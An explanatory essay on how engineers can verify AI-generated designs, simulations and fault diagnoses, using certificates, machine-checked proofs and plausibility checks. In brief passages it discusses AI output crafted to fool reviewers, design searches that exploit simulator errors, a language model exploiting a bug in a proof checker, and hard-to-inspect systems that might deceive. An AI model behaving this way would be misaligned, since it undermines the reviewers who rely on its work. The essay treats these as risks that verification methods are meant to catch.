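# Verifying AI designs and diagnoses in engineering when experts cannot check the answer directly

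## What makes an AI's engineering answer hard to check

Verifying AI-generated engineering work means deciding whether a design, simulation or fault diagnosis from an AI system is sound enough to rely on. When a senior engineer checks a junior's calculations, an outside firm recalculates a dam, or a regulator reads the file on a new aircraft, the reviewer can usually follow the reasoning, test the result, or both. With AI systems, the reasoning is often missing. A neural network that turns a list of requirements into a layout leaves no derivation. A language model will explain its answer on request, but somebody has to check the explanation too. If the answer also can't be tested in time, the responsible engineer has to accept or reject it without either check.

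To check an AI's answer, engineers need a *direct test* more than they need to understand the answer. A direct test is an observation that settles whether an answer is right before anyone relies on it. Engineers can accept a design they don't understand if it passes such a test. When they have no direct test, they use indirect checks, any of which can pass a wrong answer (a *false pass*) or reject a right one (a *false rejection*).

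### Verification and validation

Verifying a design means establishing that it meets its *specification*, the written statement of what it is supposed to achieve. Validating it means establishing that the specification was the right one to write. An amplifier can pass verification by delivering exactly the gain and bandwidth on its data sheet, yet fail validation because it runs too hot to use in a phone and nobody wrote down a limit on heat. The same distinction applies to simulations and diagnoses. Verifying a flow simulation means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validating it means checking that those equations describe the real flow. For a diagnosis, verification checks whether the AI has picked the right fault from its list, and validation checks whether the list contains the fault that matters.

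Validation matters more when design is automated. A human designer asked for the lightest bracket that holds 500 kilograms will also, without being told, make it stiff enough to survive transport and leave room for a spanner. A search program keeps only the features that improve its score. If the score counts only weight and static load, the winning bracket may well crack in its first month of vibration, and a reviewer who compares it with the specification will find nothing wrong.

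### Wireless chips that nobody can explain

A study in *Nature Communications* shows how much engineers can do without understanding a design. The study concerns chips for millimetre-wave signals, the very high radio frequencies that some 5G modems use. It was published on 30 December 2024 (Live Science, *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*). Each chip combines ordinary transistor circuits with metal shapes that guide, split or radiate waves. Designers normally assemble these piece by piece, which takes weeks of highly skilled work, Sullivan (2025) reported for Princeton's engineering school in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*.

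DeepLearning.AI's article *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, designed chip layouts by working backwards from the performance they wanted. The team represented each layout as a two-colour image, from 10 by 10 pixels for a square 200 micrometres on a side up to 25 by 25 pixels for 500 micrometres. For a training set of these images, they used conventional software to compute the electromagnetic behaviour, meaning how each structure scatters an incoming wave among its ports and how it radiates. Then they trained a neural network for each size to predict that behaviour from the image alone. This kind of network is called a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation to a slower simulation or to measurements.

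The search started from 4,000 random images. The network predicted the properties of each one, and the program selected those closest to the target, altered them at random to make a new pool of 4,000, and repeated the process. A structure 300 micrometres square took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. A 25-by-25 image has 2<sup>625</sup> possible patterns, roughly 10<sup>188</sup>, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of them and nobody could look through them all for a principle. Sullivan quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

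The team then fabricated a handful of the designs using industry-standard processes. *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* (James, 2025) highlights one of them, a broadband millimetre-wave amplifier built around asymmetrical three-port structures. The measured chips behaved much as the network had predicted and, according to Live Science, outperformed existing designs.

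Once a chip has been built and measured, it no longer matters much that the layout looks random or that a neural network stood in for the simulator, because an error in the surrogate model would have shown up as a gap between prediction and measurement. But the team built and measured only a handful of designs. Live Science reports that many of the generated designs did not work. Sullivan writes more mildly that the AI can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones and that human designers still have to correct them. Neither gives a failure rate, so the measurements are of little help in judging how far to trust an unfabricated layout from the same program.

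A second group produced equally baffling chips without a neural network. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes the work of Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Their program starts from a readable shape such as a spiral, on a grid of pixels up to seven metal layers deep. It adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after every change, and keeps the change only if performance improves. A reviewer could read the complete record of accepted changes and still not learn why the final pattern works, because the record would show only that each change improved simulated performance. A single component has about 10<sup>324</sup> possible layouts. Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips, and power amplifiers from the project exceeded 30 per cent efficiency. Chenna says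 the group cannot explain the shapes, and neither can Hashemi, who has designed such circuits by hand for nearly thirty years.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million to automate this kind of design. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises a later article in which Sengupta describes a generative model that produces a fabrication-ready structure in about six minutes. Manufacturing and measuring a chip typically takes months. Engineers will therefore be unable to measure most generated layouts, and will have to choose which ones to build on some other basis.

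### When there is no direct test

AI-designed radio chips are relatively easy to check because they are small, fairly cheap to make in samples, and quick to measure. An AI-designed bridge component that has to last fifty years is harder. Engineers can build it and load it when it is new, but the most important claim is about its condition after fifty years, and people will be crossing the bridge long before then.

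A fault diagnosis can be even harder to check. Suppose an AI system uses a pump's vibration to judge whether a bearing is damaged. A mechanic could find out by opening the pump, but that means stopping the plant, which is the expense the diagnosis was supposed to avoid. The plant may never learn whether the AI was right, because the pump stays closed if the AI reports a healthy bearing, and if it reports damage, the crew may replace the bearing and throw the old one away without inspecting it.

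Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning was used in factories. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if its correct output is unknown or would take impractical effort to find. Such programs lack a *reference answer*, an answer known to be right against which to compare the output. Testers call the source of a reference answer an oracle. Her clearest example is a program written because nobody knew the answer. She also included programs with more output than anyone could examine, and cases where testers are mistaken about what the right output is, which are validation problems.

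Engineers may be unable to run a direct test for several reasons, and it helps to find out which one applies because the remedies differ.

- The test is too slow. Corrosion, creep and fatigue take years. Harsher conditions speed them up, but then the result depends on a theory of how the harsh test relates to ordinary service.
- It costs too much, or it destroys the object. A collapse test leaves no bridge to open. Testing one casting to destruction says something about its siblings only insofar as the foundry made them all alike.
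- The failure is too rare. A fault expected once in ten million hours will almost certainly stay away during any affordable trial.
- Nobody trusts a simulator for the case. Simulation could replace a slow or dangerous trial if engineers had compared the software with measurements on similar objects. AI-designed shapes are often unlike anything in that record.
- Nobody observes the true state. This is the closed pump. Waiting does not help here, since the months go by without producing an answer.

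Engineers can buy a second specimen if they have the money, and they can wait for a slow test to finish if the decision can be delayed. But neither money nor time makes up for a missing record of what was inside the machine.

### Splitting an answer into claims

An AI's answer is usually a single drawing or sentence, so reviewers tend to judge it as a whole. But it nearly always contains several claims, some easy to test and some impossible to test. If an AI system proposed an oddly shaped cast-steel joint for a footbridge with a fifty-year design life, a reviewer could separate the proposal into claims as follows.

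| Claim | What would settle it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry can cast this shape | Cast one and measure it | Nothing much |
| A new joint carries the specified load | Load a sample in a test rig | The cost of a sample |
| The installed joint has no internal cavity | Scan it, or cut it open | Cutting destroys it; a scan may not reach every part |
| Stresses in a swaying crowd stay below the limit | A trusted simulation, or a full-scale trial | No one has compared the simulator with measurements on such shapes |
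| The joint survives fifty years of weather and traffic | Fifty years | Too slow |
| No combination of load, cold and casting flaw breaks it | No finite set of trials | Failures too rare, conditions too many |
| The specified crowd load is the right one | Evidence about future use, not about the joint | A question of validation |

The table shows where doubt remains after the easy tests, but not whether to accept the joint. It also helps prevent the common mistake of treating a good result on the second row as a reason to believe the fifth. A fluent report from the AI makes this mistake easier, since people tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong (*automation bias*).

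The sixth row differs in kind from the second. "This joint carried the load" describes one case, and one honest observation establishes it. "This joint never fails" covers every temperature, load and casting flaw the joint might meet, in any order. One failure refutes it, and even a thousand successes don't prove it. In diagnosis, likewise, opening one machine can confirm "this bearing is cracked", but confirming "this system never misses a crack" would require opening far more machines than anyone will.

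Engineers can deal with a claim that something will never happen in two ways. They can ask for a *certificate*, which is extra material, such as a proof, that makes the answer's correctness easy to check. Or they can narrow the claim, for example from "never fails" to "does not fail below this load, above this temperature, within five years, given an inspection every spring". The narrower claim is still not trivial to test, but its conditions are explicit, and it turns part of the fifty-year question into a series of shorter ones that inspectors can answer while the bridge stands.

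### Is checking easier than producing?

How worrying this is depends on whether work is generally easier to check than to produce, which AI safety researchers have argued over for years. If it is, people can give difficult engineering to AI systems and keep control by reviewing the results.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. People who could never have invented quantum mechanics can see that it explains the observations. Christiano considers it completely clear that verifying a good graphics processor or quantum computer is easier than building one, provided one can run experiments on it. He says this is "almost certainly" also true when one can judge only the design and the manufacturing process, but notes that he has less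 first-hand experience there. The USC radio chips support his claim about hardware that can be tested, since ordinary measurement could show that they worked even though thirty years of expertise was not enough to explain their designs. Only his weaker claim applies to a bridge joint, because nobody can age it by fifty years to test it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that the intuition comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists have a class of problems called NP, roughly those for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and most of them believe that solutions to some of these problems are hard to find. But checking is easier within NP because the class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding a solution. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure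 can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. Many engineering problems are also outside NP, because an NP-style check needs a formal statement of what counts as a solution. For "a safe bridge" or "software with no security holes", writing that statement may take as much work as the design.

Christiano responded to the stopping program with the example of asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very fine instruments, but you can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile. Engineers routinely do this and call it a safety factor. A beam that carries twice the required load needs a much cruder check than one that carries 1.001 times the load. This works for strength, where more is better and a tape measure or test rig can show the margin. It works less well for an inscrutable layout. A reviewer who rejected every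 design too strange to follow would have rejected all of the Princeton and USC chips. Christiano has described the same dilemma with a particle accelerator that an AI proposes to build for reasons of physics no one can follow. People can either approve it and hope for the best, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things AI could do.

Wentworth also objects that asking for a clearer answer helps with honest borderline cases but does little against somebody who is looking for work that will fool the reviewer. An attacker needs only one hidden flaw, so the reviewer has to check every place it could be. Christiano accepts that proving arbitrary software secure is harder than writing secure software, but points out that a *claimed* flaw is usually easy to confirm, because whoever found it can demonstrate the attack. Similarly, an engineer can check a suspect weld in an afternoon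 once a colleague has identified the weld and the load, but some person or program has to find it first. Wentworth adds that nobody would know about flaws too subtle to notice, so the shortage of known examples proves little. At least one is known from mathematics, where Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the error. Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, and an engineering program can also produce a hidden flaw without any intent to deceive, since a search that happens on an error in its simulator will exploit it as readily as a real improvement.

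In 2022 the two men tried their disagreement on an actual machine. Wentworth had claimed that portable air conditioners with a single hose have a serious flaw that buyers fail to notice. The hose blows room air outdoors to carry the heat away, and warm outside air leaks in to replace it. Wentworth (2022), in *Preregistration*, set out the planned experiment and both predictions, and Christiano explained his estimate in a reply. Each unit of exhaust air removes heat in proportion to the exhaust temperature minus the indoor temperature. The air that replaces it brings heat back in proportion to the outdoor temperature minus the indoor one. The share of cooling lost is therefore

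(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside).

At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F at the exhaust, the ratio is 10/50, or 20 per cent. Christiano expected a second hose to widen the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33 to 43 per cent in this comparison, while Wentworth expected the gap to grow by at least 50 per cent and most likely to double.

Both were wrong on the agreed measure. Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that with the fan on high, the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures rose from 18.7°F with one hose to 22.2°F with two, or 19 per cent. On low it rose by only 10 per cent. A control run showed why. With the machine off, the room was already 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, so the building accounted for most of the gap. Wentworth then compared indoor temperatures with those of the control run and got 2.6°F of cooling with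 one hose and 5.1°F with two, about the doubling he had predicted. But he picked that comparison after seeing the data, and the control run took place on a cooler evening. Subtracting 13.1°F from each gap instead gives a ratio of about 1.6 on high and 1.3 on low. The size of the effect remained uncertain even after a test with a dozen thermometers and a working machine in a bedroom.

Existing checks had done no better. By Wentworth's account, a product-testing site had measured temperature only within six feet of the unit, and the official efficiency rating gave 80 per cent of its weight to conditions in which indoor and outdoor temperatures differed by just 3°F. When the results came in, an engineer objected that the one-hose unit had cooled a room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is what people buy it for. This was a disagreement about the specification, which temperature measurements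 cannot settle. Wentworth was judging the machine by what a second hose would add, while the engineer was judging it by whether the room got comfortable.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, generalises from such cases, arguing that most household goods are worse than they need to be in ways buyers never spot because they don't know what to look at. Several readers answered that he was attacking the wrong claim. Checking can be easier than producing and still be hard, so a hidden defect in a refrigerator counts against Christiano only if designing a better refrigerator would take less effort than finding the defect. That seems the right reading of Christiano. But an engineer who has to sign off on an answer needs the check to be feasible, whether or not it is easier than producing the answer. Here Wentworth's narrower point holds up well: one property that is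 both essential and hard to check is enough to block acceptance, however many others pass. Another reader listed technologies, such as zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose defects came out only after people had built and sold them, in some cases decades later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the most pessimistic position in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a system more capable than people in some domain will search options they never consider, and that its outputs will act through a world they only partly understand, so people cannot tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He adds that if people could foresee every effect of a plan, the system that made it would be much weaker than they are in that domain. His example is again an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who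 saw the complete design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they didn't have.

The radio chips fit Yudkowsky's premise but not his conclusion, because their designers could not work out the behaviour from the drawing but measured it instead. Thirteenth-century owners of an air conditioner could likewise have put a hand in front of the vent. Yudkowsky's main concern, however, is with actions on which people get only one try, by systems that may be trying to deceive them, and a bench test of a chip involves neither. Ordinary engineering comes closest to his case when a design has a harmful effect that its owner would not think to measure. Refrigerators and air conditioners passed every cooling test they were given, and they ran on chlorofluorocarbons for some four decades before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these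 gases could destroy the ozone layer.

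## Asking for an answer that comes with a proof or certificate

A reviewer can often shift most of the work of searching an AI's design for hidden flaws to the AI by asking for a certificate, which is extra material that makes an answer easy to check. The AI may need days to find a certificate, but checking it can take minutes, and no one has to understand how the AI reached the answer.

### Proving that no better answer exists

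Suppose a workshop makes x batches of small brackets and y batches of large ones. A large batch earns twice as much, so the workshop wants to maximise x + 2y. Machine time limits production to x + y ≤ 4, and the 6 tonnes of steel in stock limit it to x + 3y ≤ 6. Neither x nor y can be negative. An AI system reports that the best possible value is 5, from three small batches and one large.

Substituting x = 3 and y = 1 shows that this plan stays within both limits and earns 5. But some other plan might earn 5.2, and trying alternatives can't rule that out, because with fractions of a batch there are infinitely many. The AI can rule it out with one more instruction, which is to add the two constraints and halve the result:

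(x + y) + (x + 3y) ≤ 4 + 6

2x + 4y ≤ 10

x + 2y ≤ 5

Every plan that meets both limits also meets half their sum, so no such plan earns more than 5. The certificate consists of the plan and the two multipliers, one half for each limit. It would prove the answer even if the AI had guessed it.

A program that had stopped searching too early could not produce such a certificate. For example, four small batches and no large ones earn 4, which is not the best possible, so no multipliers can prove that it is. When a linear problem like this one has a best answer, a theorem called strong duality guarantees that there are multipliers to prove it is the best. A reviewer can therefore reject any answer that comes without them.

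Some problems are harder, such as when the workshop can make only whole batches. The multipliers may then leave a gap between what the best known plan earns and the lowest upper limit they give, and closing that gap may take a proof with an enormous number of cases. The gap is still worth knowing, because if the AI's plan earns 98 and the multipliers show that no plan can earn more than 100, the manager knows the AI's plan is within about 2 per cent of the best.

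### Machine-checked proofs

Most engineering claims need a longer argument than halving a sum. For these claims, the certificate is a full mathematical proof, written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq so that a computer can check it. Someone first writes a model of the object and the theorem to prove about it. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects it if any step does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

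Asking for a proof suits language models, which produce many confident but wrong answers along with good work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

The kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, so nobody has to read the proof. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the object, and the proof software itself. When a new Lean proof appears, people now ask whether a language model might have exploited a bug in the kernel. Keles says a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs. It compares the theorem in a submission with the one its users posed.

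Bad definitions are harder to catch. A theorem that a bracket survives every load above 500 kilograms and below 400 is true even of a cardboard bracket, because no load is both. Anyone would notice this in a short theorem, but real ones are long. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to read the about 6.5 million lines of proof the agents wrote, but people do need to carefully read the about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model on which the proofs rest.

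### Why chip designers use proofs for final approval

Chip designers have worked for decades with designs that nobody can read. An engineer describes a digital circuit in a programming language, and software turns the description into a network of logic gates, which it repeatedly rearranges to save space, power and time. The result may have hundreds of millions of gates. A program called an equivalence checker then compares the final network with the approved description, looking for any input on which the two would behave differently. If it finds one, the engineer can run that input to reproduce the failure. If it proves that there are none, the network does what the approved description does, even if its structure looks strange.

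Testing alone can't show that a chip will always divide correctly. A division unit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong, because a lookup table lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that the flaw would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, and took a charge of $475 million to cover replacements. A finished chip can't be rewired the way software can be patched, so manufacturers want the proof before the layout goes to the factory.

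Digital logic is unusually well suited to proof. Its signals are 0 or 1, it has a finite number of states, and for a divider, arithmetic provides an undisputed specification. The AI-designed radio chips have none of these advantages because their behaviour depends on continuous electromagnetic fields. Even a chip that passes its equivalence check can have a manufacturing defect, so factories still test each chip.

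AI has made this kind of proof much cheaper. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a formal-methods specialist, working alone with AI agents on consumer subscriptions, went from application software to a manufacture-ready chip layout in five weeks, with machine verification at every layer. The project suggests that cost is no longer a good reason to leave proofs out, though one expert's work can't show what an ordinary engineering team would manage, and the author doesn't claim it does.

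### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Most software has had no proofs because they took experts years to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem produced many of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

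The team took its specifications from existing fuzz tests for the libraries, which belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test implies an expected outcome, which the team rewrote as a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A fuzz test might try billions of inputs, out of more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs under 64 MB.

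Anyone relying on these libraries needs to know the bounds as well:

- The proofs cover the entry points in the tests, not everything a library can do.
- They assume a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, and a Linux system that behaves as the model describes.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most desktop computers and servers run different machine code, which a compiler produces separately.
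- Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched version and not to copies already in use.

Exiting normally is also a weak requirement. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would meet it, unless the test included an assertion about the output image.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a project that proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. The team worked on compiled code because a proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates it correctly. Leip adds that this approach lets a single model of the processor serve many programming languages. Keles agrees that it reduces what people must trust, but considers the remainder still huge, because the models of the processor and of Linux both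 have to be right.

### What a proof leaves open

Suppose the workshop misread its stock list and has 5 tonnes of steel instead of 6. The certificate still has no errors, but the plan needs a tonne that isn't there, and the most the workshop can earn is 4.5. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes the general point that a proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world. Similarly, a proof that simulation code solves its equations accurately doesn't show that they are the right equations.

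The gap can easily widen when an AI also writes the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from plain language into formal requirements are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so verification based on them risks false assurance. Suppose an engineer writes that a relief valve must open when pressure exceeds 10 bar. A formula requiring the valve to open *at some later time* seems like a fair translation, but a valve that opens a year later satisfies it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, report that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They accept that AI-written formal models are very good at finding bugs, but deny that a fully automatic run answers the question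 "is this code correct?"

Engineers can test a model before proving anything about it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the main Python interpreter into Lean, function by function, and run each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 per cent of the interpreter, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. Readers still have to check what the proofs assume. One function counts the numbers in a range, such as every third number from 1 to 100, and every proof about it assumes that the step is not zero, which has to be ensured separately.

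Another remedy is to break the object on purpose. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the DeepMind team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the Signal code and proved that each one violated a security theorem. If the theorems had still held, the specification would have been too weak. This doesn't show that the specification would catch every bug, and the proofs covered only one-to-one conversations and left out key generation. But the test takes little effort, and a reviewer can ask for a similar check of whether an engineering specification excludes a design that failed in service.

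### How far proofs reach into the physical world

Some researchers want to use proofs to establish the safety of AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. In a chemical plant, the model would describe how pressure responds to the valves, and the specification might set a maximum pressure.

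*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, compares this proposal with what structural engineers already do when they model the forces in a building or bridge and estimate tolerances. The critic thinks the proposal goes far beyond such methods because it is meant to produce formal guarantees from the model. Structural engineers multiply their calculated loads by a safety factor because they know the model is approximate, and a proof about the model doesn't make it more accurate.

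*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the objection further. The speaker argues that proposals involving biology would need a model far beyond the state of the art, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

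In the comments on the critical essay, one advocate of provable safety replied that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified, and that AI's growing mathematical ability would soon change what is practical. The software proofs of autumn 2026 support the prediction about mathematics. The critics' main point still stands, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve a model of corrosion. Still, the advice about design is good engineering practice. For example, a programmer who needs to know that a program will stop can use only loops with a fixed number of repeats. Similarly, an engineer can tell the AI to use only parts and arrangements whose behaviour has a well-tested model. This restriction rules out some excellent designs, including the radio chips.

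### Which claims can carry a certificate

A certificate is worth demanding when the claim concerns optimality, logic or a controller with known limits. For a controller, the proof can be simple. Suppose a controller removes a fifth of the error in a tank's water level every minute, and disturbances add at most 1 centimetre in that time. If the error is now at most 5 centimetres, a minute later it is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. This proves that the error, checked every minute, will never exceed 5 centimetres, which no number of trials could establish. The proof also shows which assumptions to monitor. If a valve wears and the controller removes only a tenth of the error, the sum becomes 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, and the proof no longer applies.

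| Claim | What to ask the AI for | What still needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No cheaper layout meets these requirements | Multipliers, or another proved bound | The requirements and the prices |
| The final circuit matches the approved one | An equivalence proof | The approved description; manufacturing defects |
| The control program never commands both valves open | A proof covering every state of the program | Wiring, and valves that stick |
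| The water level stays within 5 centimetres | A range the error cannot leave | The valve's response; the size of disturbances |
| A healthy machine could not give these readings | A derivation of the contradiction | Whether the sensors work; which part has failed |

The last row shows about as much as a certificate usually proves in fault diagnosis. If a meter shows flow beyond a closed valve and the pipe has no other inlet, something is wrong, but logic alone can't determine whether it is the valve, the meter or the drawing of the pipes.

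An AI can't yet certify how long a joint will withstand fatigue and corrosion, but it can prove a conditional version of the claim. If a crack starts no longer than 2 millimetres, grows by at most 0.5 millimetres a year and becomes dangerous at 20 millimetres, the joint has at least 36 years. The arithmetic is certain, but the assumed growth rate could be wrong. If salt water doubles it, the joint has 18 years, and only tests on steel in salt water can show whether it does. With human use, there is often no rate to measure. A proof can establish that a machine won't start while its guard is open, but no equation predicts whether the operators will tape down the guard's switch because it slows them down.

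## Conditions that any correct answer must meet

When an AI can't supply a proof, a reviewer can still check its answer against *plausibility conditions*, which every correct answer must satisfy. For example, a pump's output power can't exceed its input power, so a reviewer can reject a claim that it does without knowing the right figure. Failing a condition counts against an answer, but passing doesn't prove it right, because many wrong answers also conserve energy.

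Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that AI output is plausible by construction, so the fact that an answer looks reasonable is little evidence that it is correct. A useful condition must be specific enough for an answer to fail it. For example, a reviewer could require that the heat leaving the hot water equal the heat entering the cold water to within 1 per cent, rather than that the temperatures look sensible. The reviewer should also note why the condition must hold and when that reason applies, preferably before seeing the answer.

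### Checking a heat exchanger by hand

Suppose an AI system designs a heat exchanger in which hot and cold water flow in opposite directions on either side of thin metal walls. Hot water enters at 2 kg/s and cools from 80 to 50 °C. Cold water enters at 3 kg/s and warms from 20 to 40 °C. The AI gives the total wall area as 1.5 m² without a derivation.

The reviewer can start with units. Water's specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, is 4.18 kJ/kg K. Multiplying it by a flow in kg/s and a temperature change in K gives kJ/s, or kilowatts, the correct unit for heat flow. Unit checks catch missing quantities and mixed unit systems. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton seconds, a 4.45-fold error. But unit checks can't catch a wrong numerical factor, since half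 the correct heat flow is still in kilowatts.

Next comes conservation of energy. If no heat escapes, the hot side must lose what the cold side gains:

2 × 4.18 × (80 − 50) = 250.8 kW

3 × 4.18 × (40 − 20) = 250.8 kW

If the AI had claimed that the cold water leaves at 45 °C, the cold side would gain 313.5 kW, which is 62.7 kW more than the hot side loses. The exact match at 40 °C is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI may have calculated that temperature from the same equation. A balance is stronger evidence when the two sides come from separate sources, such as two sets of meters on a running plant.

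The heat transfer also has a theoretical maximum. Heat doesn't flow by itself from cold to hot, so the hot water can't leave below 20 °C. Cooling it to 20 °C would release 2 × 4.18 × 60 = 501.6 kW, and no exchanger could transfer more between these two streams. The design transfers exactly half of this maximum.

If the AI also supplied its sizing program, the reviewer can try extreme cases. With almost no wall area, each stream should leave at its inlet temperature. With an enormous area, the hot water should approach 20 °C and the cold water 60 °C. A program that predicts 65 °C is wrong, even if its answer for 1.5 m² looks fine. If the two channels have the same shape, then by symmetry, swapping the streams between them shouldn't change the heat flow. The reviewer can also try a case with a known solution. When the two streams have equal flows and specific heats, and the wall passes as much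 heat per degree as either stream carries per degree, a counterflow exchanger transfers exactly half the maximum.

Engineers who write structural simulations have standard checks for such conditions. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a set of test problems for AI-written simulation code, lists patch tests, equilibrium, symmetry, energy consistency and mesh convergence. In a patch test, the engineer stretches a simulated block uniformly, and the program has to reproduce the uniform strain even if the mesh is irregular. In a convergence study, the engineer makes the mesh finer and finer, and the answer should settle towards one value.

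None of this tests the 1.5 m². For that the reviewer needs the conductance, meaning the heat that passes through the whole wall per degree of difference between the streams. The difference is 40 K at one end and 30 K at the other, and the correct average is the logarithmic mean:

mean difference = (40 − 30) / ln(40/30) = 34.8 K

conductance = 250.8 / 34.8 = 7.2 kW/K

The effectiveness method avoids the mean temperature. It starts from the share of the maximum heat that the exchanger transfers, 0.5, and from the heat each stream carries per degree, 8.36 kW/K for the hot water and 12.54 for the cold, a ratio of 2/3:

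conductance = 8.36 × ln[(1 − 0.5 × 2/3) / (1 − 0.5)] / (1 − 2/3) = 7.2 kW/K

Both calculations simplify to 25.08 × ln(4/3) because they come from the same equations, so their agreement checks the arithmetic but isn't a second confirmation of the answer. They would still agree if they shared a false assumption, such as perfect counterflow or a wall that conducts equally well along its whole length.

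Dividing 7.2 kW/K by the claimed area of 1.5 m² gives a heat transfer coefficient of 4.8 kW/m² K, which is the rate at which each square metre of wall must transfer heat per degree of temperature difference.

### When the reviewer's assumption is wrong

A reviewer who pictures a shell-and-tube exchanger, a bundle of tubes inside a cylinder, will find 4.8 absurdly high. Engineering ToolBox's *Heat Exchangers*, a table of typical coefficients, lists at most 1.2 with liquid on both sides of the tubes, and a page from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering lists 0.8 to 2 for water-to-water exchangers. By those figures, the AI's exchanger is far too small.

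But the AI may have meant a plate exchanger, a stack of thin corrugated sheets. Haslego and Polley (2002), in *Designing Plate-and-Frame Heat Exchangers*, write that plate exchangers commonly reach three to four times the heat transfer coefficient of shell-and-tube ones. Their worked example, with hot water and brine, gives 918 Btu/(h·ft²·°F), or about 5.2 kW/(m²·K).

| Source | Type | Coefficient (kW/m² K) | Area for 7.2 kW/K |
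|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering ToolBox | Tubular, liquid to liquid | 0.15–1.2 | 48–6 m² |
| FAMU-FSU College of Engineering | Water to water | 0.8–2 | 9–3.6 m² |
| Engineering ToolBox | Plate, liquid to liquid | 1–4 | 7.2–1.8 m² |
| Haslego and Polley | Plate, one water–brine case | 5.2 | 1.4 m² |

So 4.8 is not believable for ordinary tubes. For plates, it is above one published range but below the value in a worked example. Roetzel and Spang (2010) warn in *C3 Typical Values of Overall Heat Transfer Coefficients* that their ranges are for preliminary design and that special cases can fall outside them. The upper values are for favourable conditions, such as fast flow and clean surfaces.

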